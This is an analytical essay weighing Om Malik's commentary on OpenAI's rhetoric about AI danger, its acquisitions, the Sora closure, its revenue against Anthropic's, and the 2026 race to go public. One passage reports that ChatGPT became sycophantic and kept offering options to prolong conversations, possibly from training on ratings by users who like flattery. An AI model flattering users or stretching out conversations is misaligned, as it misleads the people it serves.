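Early on Friday, 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* takes this account from the criminal complaint. Altman responded with a blog post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Malik published "Eat Your Words" six days after the attack. He also mentioned gunfire at the house, but OpenAI said the shooting, which happened near Altman's property, was unrelated.

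Malik objected that Altman could not spend years calling his product an existential threat and then expect calm at once. He attributed those years of alarm to a loop in which AI companies need fear to justify the funding that builds their product, and the product then justifies more fear. A company that tried to leave the loop would suffer financially, because measured language "does not get an $850 billion valuation".

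Malik borrowed a dilemma from Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker. If AI is as dangerous as its makers claim, people with no democratic mandate are leading everyone towards catastrophe. If it isn't, investors have overpaid and the economy will suffer when they find out. The dilemma leaves out other possibilities. AI could be dangerous in ways that governments can control and still be worth most of what investors have paid. It could also be both catastrophic and overpriced.

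The half about democracy is stronger because it holds even if every warning is honest. Platformer's column offers some evidence for it. While Altman called for democratic control of AI, OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its own liability.

Malik compared all this to the boom in electric scooters. He estimated that venture capitalists put about $5 billion into scooter-rental companies between 2017 and 2019, on the promise that scooters would end car culture. Bird went bankrupt and most of the others have closed or shrunk drastically, but the scooters are still on the pavements. Malik concluded that a technology can be real while the story around it is "financial, not a description of reality", though he granted that AI is far more consequential than scooters. The comparison supports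 his claim that investors pay for big stories, but it offers little support for his claim about fear, because scooter companies did not raise money by warning that their product was dangerous.

OpenAI's public fundraising looks more like the scooter pitch than Malik allows. When OpenAI announced its $122 billion round, it wrote about users, revenue, computing power and a planned "superapp", but did not mention danger. Its executives may talk differently in private meetings, but the public evidence suggests that ambition accounts for most of the appeal to investors that Malik attributes to fear.

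Malik was also angry with two other executives. One was Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy and a former political operative, who had blamed "doomers" for the violence and called some of the public conversation "not necessarily responsible". Malik called this deflection, and Altman's own record supports the charge. The other was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Malik says Amodei warns about models too dangerous to release, releases them, and then uses the warnings to raise money. Malik wished he had written a line that Chayka quoted from Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, who called Anthropic an arsonist selling fire extinguishers. But a company that really feared a model might also hold it back, add safeguards and release it later, and Malik doesn't say how he would distinguish real fear from a way to raise money.

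### The "end of the world" remark

The essay's central quotation is Altman's statement that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. Malik gave no date for it, but Altman said it on stage at an Airbnb conference in early June 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported it among several provocative remarks, including one about a "mega-bubble" in the economy. In the same interview Altman said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged that he was at least partly joking. A looser version of the quotation still circulates online without its context, according to Tom's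 Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*.

OpenAI did not exist until that December, so Altman had no AI product to advertise when he made the remark. But he was about to help start a laboratory, so he may still have had a reason to talk about danger. Fear probably helped OpenAI raise its first money. Musk, a co-founder and donor, had warned in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and donors to a charity get no financial return. Malik's loop may describe OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit better than its later funding rounds.

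Altman also said similar things in earnest. In a 2015 blog post he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he compared work on AI to the Manhattan Project. Malik is right that Altman used this language for years, though Malik chose one of the less serious examples.

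### Whether a profitable warning can be sincere

Talk of danger helps AI companies raise money, so Malik concludes that raising money is its purpose. But a company that sells flood insurance also profits from warning about floods, and its warnings may be both honest and accurate. The profit is a good reason to check those warnings against other people's.

Many people with no AI product to sell have given the same warning. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed the 2023 statement. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely about the risks. Malik doesn't discuss them, and his loop can't explain why they are worried. It might explain why their worry gets so much attention when chief executives repeat it.

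Fear also has drawbacks for the companies. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cites a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too fast. He also argues that the chief executives were being honest, pointing to Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find security flaws in decades-old software. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, evidently saw alarm as a competitor's weakness. In a memo to staff that April, Dresser wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. By the third quarter Anthropic was taking in more money than OpenAI, so fear hadn't driven its customers away, though this doesn't show that fear attracted them.

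Altman's later conduct doesn't make clear whether his talk of danger was a sales pitch. In August 2026, UnHerd (2026) described him as more willing to slow development in order to cooperate with Washington. A company would give up a lot by slowing down just to keep up a sales pitch. But the same article noted that OpenAI had lost ground to its rivals, and a company that has fallen behind gives up less by slowing down, especially if the companies ahead of it have to slow down too.

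### "A few billion dollars"

Malik wrote that without the apocalyptic language, what remains is "a very good software product", worth "I don't know, a few billion dollars". His guess was much too low, since OpenAI was already taking in that much every two or three months, at $2 billion a month. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the level of a year earlier.

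OpenAI's losses are a better argument for a low valuation. Its adjusted operating loss for that quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Investors who accept that are paying for the future, as Malik said they were. But the story alone doesn't explain the rising valuation. Between March and November, the valuation rose by almost half, to $1.25 trillion, while annualized revenue more than doubled, to $50 billion. The valuation therefore fell from about 35 times revenue to 25 times.

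OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that OpenAI had also cut the size and valuation of the funding round it was trying to close.

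Malik advised companies to "say what the thing does", and for the newest models a plain description is dramatic enough. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that finds flaws in old software, the week before Platformer's column appeared. By August, according to UnHerd, OpenAI had an unreleased model, Astra, that could solve long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in controlled settings. These abilities are a long way from causing extinction and don't vindicate the 2015 remark, but they do make "a very good software product" an incomplete description. They also didn't guarantee sales. The Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's stalled revenue mainly on the weak debut of GPT-6.2.

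## Hardware, scattered products and the race to sell shares

Malik thought OpenAI was trying to do too many things at once and announcing each new one partly to raise its valuation. He first argued this in May 2025, writing about a device that hardly anyone outside the company had seen.

### The purchase of io

On 21 May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io Products, Jony Ive's hardware start-up, for $6.5 billion in OpenAI shares. The company had 55 employees, several of them senior designers from Apple. In an essay published the same day, Malik complained that Altman and Ive had released a nine-minute video in which they told viewers nothing about the product. It reminded him of the films in which Ive used to talk about chips and aluminium, and he concluded that the two men wanted people to believe they were "building the next Apple". That was a common reading. Kopytoff, Kahn and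 Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*, called the deal a move to create the next iPhone. Malik also saw a financial motive, since talk of a mystery device would help Altman raise more billions at a higher valuation.

Malik showed how large the price was by comparing it with the $6.1 billion at which investors had valued all of OpenAI in 2021. The comparison makes the purchase look more reckless than it was. By May 2025 OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, and it already owned 23 percent of io, as Malik mentioned in the longer version of the essay, reposted as *AI Age Brings The Biggest Acquhire*. It therefore paid about $5 billion for the rest, according to VICE's *Jony Ive, Iconic Designer for Apple, Joins OpenAI*, and gave up less than 2 percent of itself.

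The next day, Malik's *OpenAI, Jony Ive & the Art of the Deal* offered a few more clues, only two of them from unnamed sources. He had "learned" that there were a few prototypes, "nowhere close to being in production". He had also heard "on the grapevine", a weaker kind of sourcing, that Ive's operation was burning a lot of money. Someone had told him the terms of the deal too, but he didn't publish them because he couldn't verify them. This makes the claim about prototypes a little more credible, since he evidently had some standard for what he would print.

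The rest is inference. An analyst in Taiwan who follows Apple's suppliers had predicted a launch in 2027, and Malik wondered whether that was optimistic. He thought Ive's co-founders, Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan, were superb at the design and mechanics of a device but would need to hire specialists in the technology inside it. He also argued that the deal helped everyone involved. OpenAI would take over Ive's bills, and Altman would have a new story for investors. SoftBank, which had just led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, would benefit if the valuation rose. Ive and Altman had earlier tried to raise money for the device from SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, and Malik offered only a guess at why Son hadn't invested.

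He wrote that the purchase "doesn't cost anything" because OpenAI paid in shares. But it cost existing shareholders part of their company, and those shares have probably tripled in value since. He correctly forecast that the valuation would balloon, and it reached $852 billion within a year. The device may have contributed, but revenue was also growing very fast, and that growth is nearly enough to explain the valuation by itself.

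OpenAI had not released the device by April 2026, when Manton Reece expected it within a year. It doesn't appear to have released it since. The delay fits what Malik's source told him. His doubt about 2027 can't be settled until that year is over.

One of his readers raised a more basic problem in the comments. If the device has to talk to a phone, it could simply be an app. The reader thought the Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant, had the same flaw. Altman and Ive had described a device that would, like a phone, fit in a pocket or on a desk, and would also be aware of its user's surroundings, according to NextDraft's *Left to Their Own Devices*.

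Malik also wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI became the first privately owned company worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI passed that mark in November 2026, while still private, but Musk's SpaceX probably did so first. According to a summary on Recall, SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion when it prepared to list that June, so its private shareholders must have thought it was worth more than a trillion some time before.

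### Side quests

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had called for focus at a staff meeting. Understanding AI's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its AI video app* (2026) gives a fuller version of her best-known line: "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests."

Malik responded on 17 March with "OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)". He agreed with the diagnosis. OpenAI had announced Sora, a browser called Atlas, a hardware device and a "TikTok-for-AI", all with the same breathless urgency, while Anthropic "ate its lunch". The list seems to count Sora twice, since the "TikTok-for-AI" is probably the Sora app, which Newport called clearly inspired by TikTok in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*. Malik's better evidence of disorder was that the Sora team sat in the research division while launching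 a consumer product.

He was more interested in why OpenAI would let it become public. The Journal had written that it "reviewed" a transcript of the meeting. Malik took this as a sign of a controlled leak, in which the company shows a reporter what it wants the public to read. In his view, Simo chose every phrase for outsiders, including her description of Anthropic's success as a "wake-up call". Admitting a weakness would make OpenAI look realistic to investors and customers.

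The word "reviewed" isn't enough to support Malik's guess. Reporters use it for any document they have seen but may not possess, including a transcript that a nervous employee shows them on a screen but refuses to send. His guess is still reasonable, because he knew the business well and companies do leak in this way. But only someone who was involved could confirm it, since nothing OpenAI or its rivals do later can.

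Malik then connected the story to other news. Reuters had reported that OpenAI was discussing a joint venture worth about $10 billion with private-equity firms, which would push its products into the companies they owned. OpenAI had also formed alliances with McKinsey and three other consultancies. He concluded that all this was for the bankers and institutional investors who would price OpenAI's shares. OpenAI needed to convince them that it had sorted out its problems, could win corporate customers, and was ahead with both consumers and companies.

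But a company losing business customers to Anthropic would do all of these things even if it never planned to sell shares. Malik's argument about the timing is stronger. OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for an IPO less than three months later, and since such papers take months to prepare, its executives were very likely thinking about one in March. They could have wanted focus both to compete with Anthropic and to prepare for an IPO.

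Malik was puzzled that OpenAI had hired many former Facebook staff, including Simo, who used to run the Facebook app. They knew how to keep people using a product but had little experience of selling to companies. He thought he could see their influence in ChatGPT, which had become sycophantic and kept offering further options to prolong a conversation. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that the former Facebook staff were responsible. A chatbot can also become sycophantic because its developers train it on ratings from users who like flattery.

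Malik predicted that OpenAI would next poach a big name from Salesforce or a similar firm to lead its corporate sales. It had already done so in December 2025, when Dresser, its chief revenue officer, arrived from Slack, which Salesforce owns. Malik was an early investor in Slack, so it is strange that he missed this. The hire also weakens his portrayal of OpenAI as staffed for the wrong job.

### Sora's closure and the "superapp"

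Later in March, Altman told staff that OpenAI would close Sora. The Journal, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*, reported that the decision covered the app, the developer version and plans for video inside ChatGPT. The app was to close on 26 April and the developer version on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and OpenAI wanted to move the resources to more profitable work.

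The Sora closure is the best test of whether OpenAI's talk of focus was only for show, because it was expensive. In December Disney had pledged to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters to Sora, and VentureBeat (2026) relayed a report by The Hollywood Reporter that the deal was off. A company that wanted only to look disciplined could have found a cheaper way. But investors like to see a loss-making product closed, so the cost doesn't rule out Malik's reading.

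Malik returned to the subject at the end of March in his essay on the $122 billion round. In the passage that Reece quoted, Malik described OpenAI as "quietly pivoting" to a "superapp" for developers and business users, with coding assistants at the centre, because Anthropic was beating it in that market. Reece doubted that this was a pivot, arguing that OpenAI was still going to release a hardware device, "which is clearly a consumer product".

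OpenAI's description of the superapp supports Reece's view. In its funding announcement, OpenAI promised to combine ChatGPT, Codex (its coding tool), browsing and its other agents in one product. ChatGPT is the most popular consumer AI product, so an app built around it is not only for businesses. OpenAI argued that people who use ChatGPT at home bring it to work, which would make the consumer product a sales channel for the corporate one. In September 2026 Altman announced "dots", personal-assistant agents meant to compete with Meta's Muse, according to a photo caption in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

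But OpenAI's revenue was shifting in the direction Malik described. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference that enterprise revenue grew 32 percent from June to July, while total annualized revenue grew 20 percent. In March, companies had provided about 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue. If that share was the same in June, the rest of its revenue grew by only about 12 percent. OpenAI kept its consumer products, so "pivot" is too strong a word, but it did change its priorities, and the change outlasted its plan to go public in 2026. If executives had made the change only to impress the bankers, they had less reason to maintain it once the IPO slipped.

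### OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's

In mid-March Malik put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $25 billion, $10 billion of it from companies, and its audience at 900 million people a week. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) gives the same $25 billion as an estimate for February. Anthropic's annualized revenue was lower, but it had more than doubled since the end of 2025, from $9 billion to over $19 billion, and had been about $14 billion only a few weeks earlier. Dario Amodei had confirmed that the company added $6 billion in annualized revenue in February alone. Malik attributed almost all of that increase, equivalent to about $500 million in monthly sales, to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

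Malik thought growth like that would make a prospectus attractive "without a PR campaign to explain it". He wrote that Anthropic had no friends in Washington, since the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. But it had developers as customers, and he thought they were the ones who mattered.

OpenAI disputes the comparison because the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole payment, including Amazon's cut. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, OpenAI counted only the share that Microsoft passed on, reportedly 20 percent. At that rate, a $100 sale would have added $100 to Anthropic's revenue and $20 to OpenAI's. Accounting rules permit either method, depending on which company controls the service before the customer receives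 it. The objection is fair, so a small gap between the two totals means little.

By the summer, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in revenue was probably too large to be explained by the share that Amazon and the other clouds keep. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month in March, and at that rate it would have made about $12 billion over the same six months. For the two companies to be level, the clouds would have had to keep more than a quarter of Anthropic's reported revenue, which is possible but seems high.

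Anthropic also reported operating income of $974 million for the second quarter but warned that its growth would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). Its filing includes a loss of $80.7 billion, which is five times its half-year revenue and so can hardly be day-to-day spending.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later conceded that the company had slowed down in the first half of the year. Deutscher reported that Brockman dated the recovery to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and partly credited its coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an office product. GPT-6 Astra followed. Annualized revenue reached $50 billion by the end of September, twice the February figure, and then stalled.

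Brockman's account agrees with Malik's on the main point. OpenAI was in trouble in March, and it recovered by selling the kind of product Malik had said it should concentrate on. The recovery also shows how quickly a company's position can change. Malik described Anthropic's lead as if it came from focus, but three months later a better model helped OpenAI at least as much as focus did, and a disappointing one, GPT-6.2, seems to have ended the run.

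### Three companies and the stock market

Malik described a three-horse race to the stock market between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and wrote that "OpenAI isn't the leading pony." This was the clearest prediction in his March essay, and it came true. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). It debuted at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI has still not listed. Malik doesn't seem to have written another essay on the company since the spring.

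Malik was less accurate about the urgency. He believed the chance to go public was "real" but "short", partly because the money available was limited. The Economist had calculated that if all three companies sold 15 percent of their shares, they would raise about as much as every American IPO of the past decade combined. Anthropic ended up selling 5 to 6 percent, and SpaceX sold 4 to 5 percent if it achieved the valuation it wanted. One of Malik's readers had expected this, and complained in the comments that a company could claim an enormous valuation by selling only 5 percent of itself. Selling so little left more money for the next company, and eight months after Malik's warning, investors were still willing to buy a record amount of stock.

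He also thought money from the Gulf might be becoming scarce, because governments there were busy with a war that had reached the Strait of Hormuz, and that investors in New York and London would have to replace it. Two weeks later OpenAI closed its $122 billion private round. In October investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading its next round with the American firm Coatue, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Malik had written only that the Gulf funds had other concerns "at present", and he may have been right about March. But his May 2025 remark that a "pot of gold" awaited OpenAI in the Middle East has proved more accurate.

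In September Altman gave a non-financial reason for OpenAI to wait, telling Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and others were calling for the industry to slow down. Altman may well have meant it, but safety can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was at the centre of the same controversy and listed two months later.

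Price probably contributed to the IPO delay. In June, before the controversy, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. By September, investors in a private round were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Investors showed less interest than the company had hoped, and it cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion and the size of the round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the smaller round was still incomplete.
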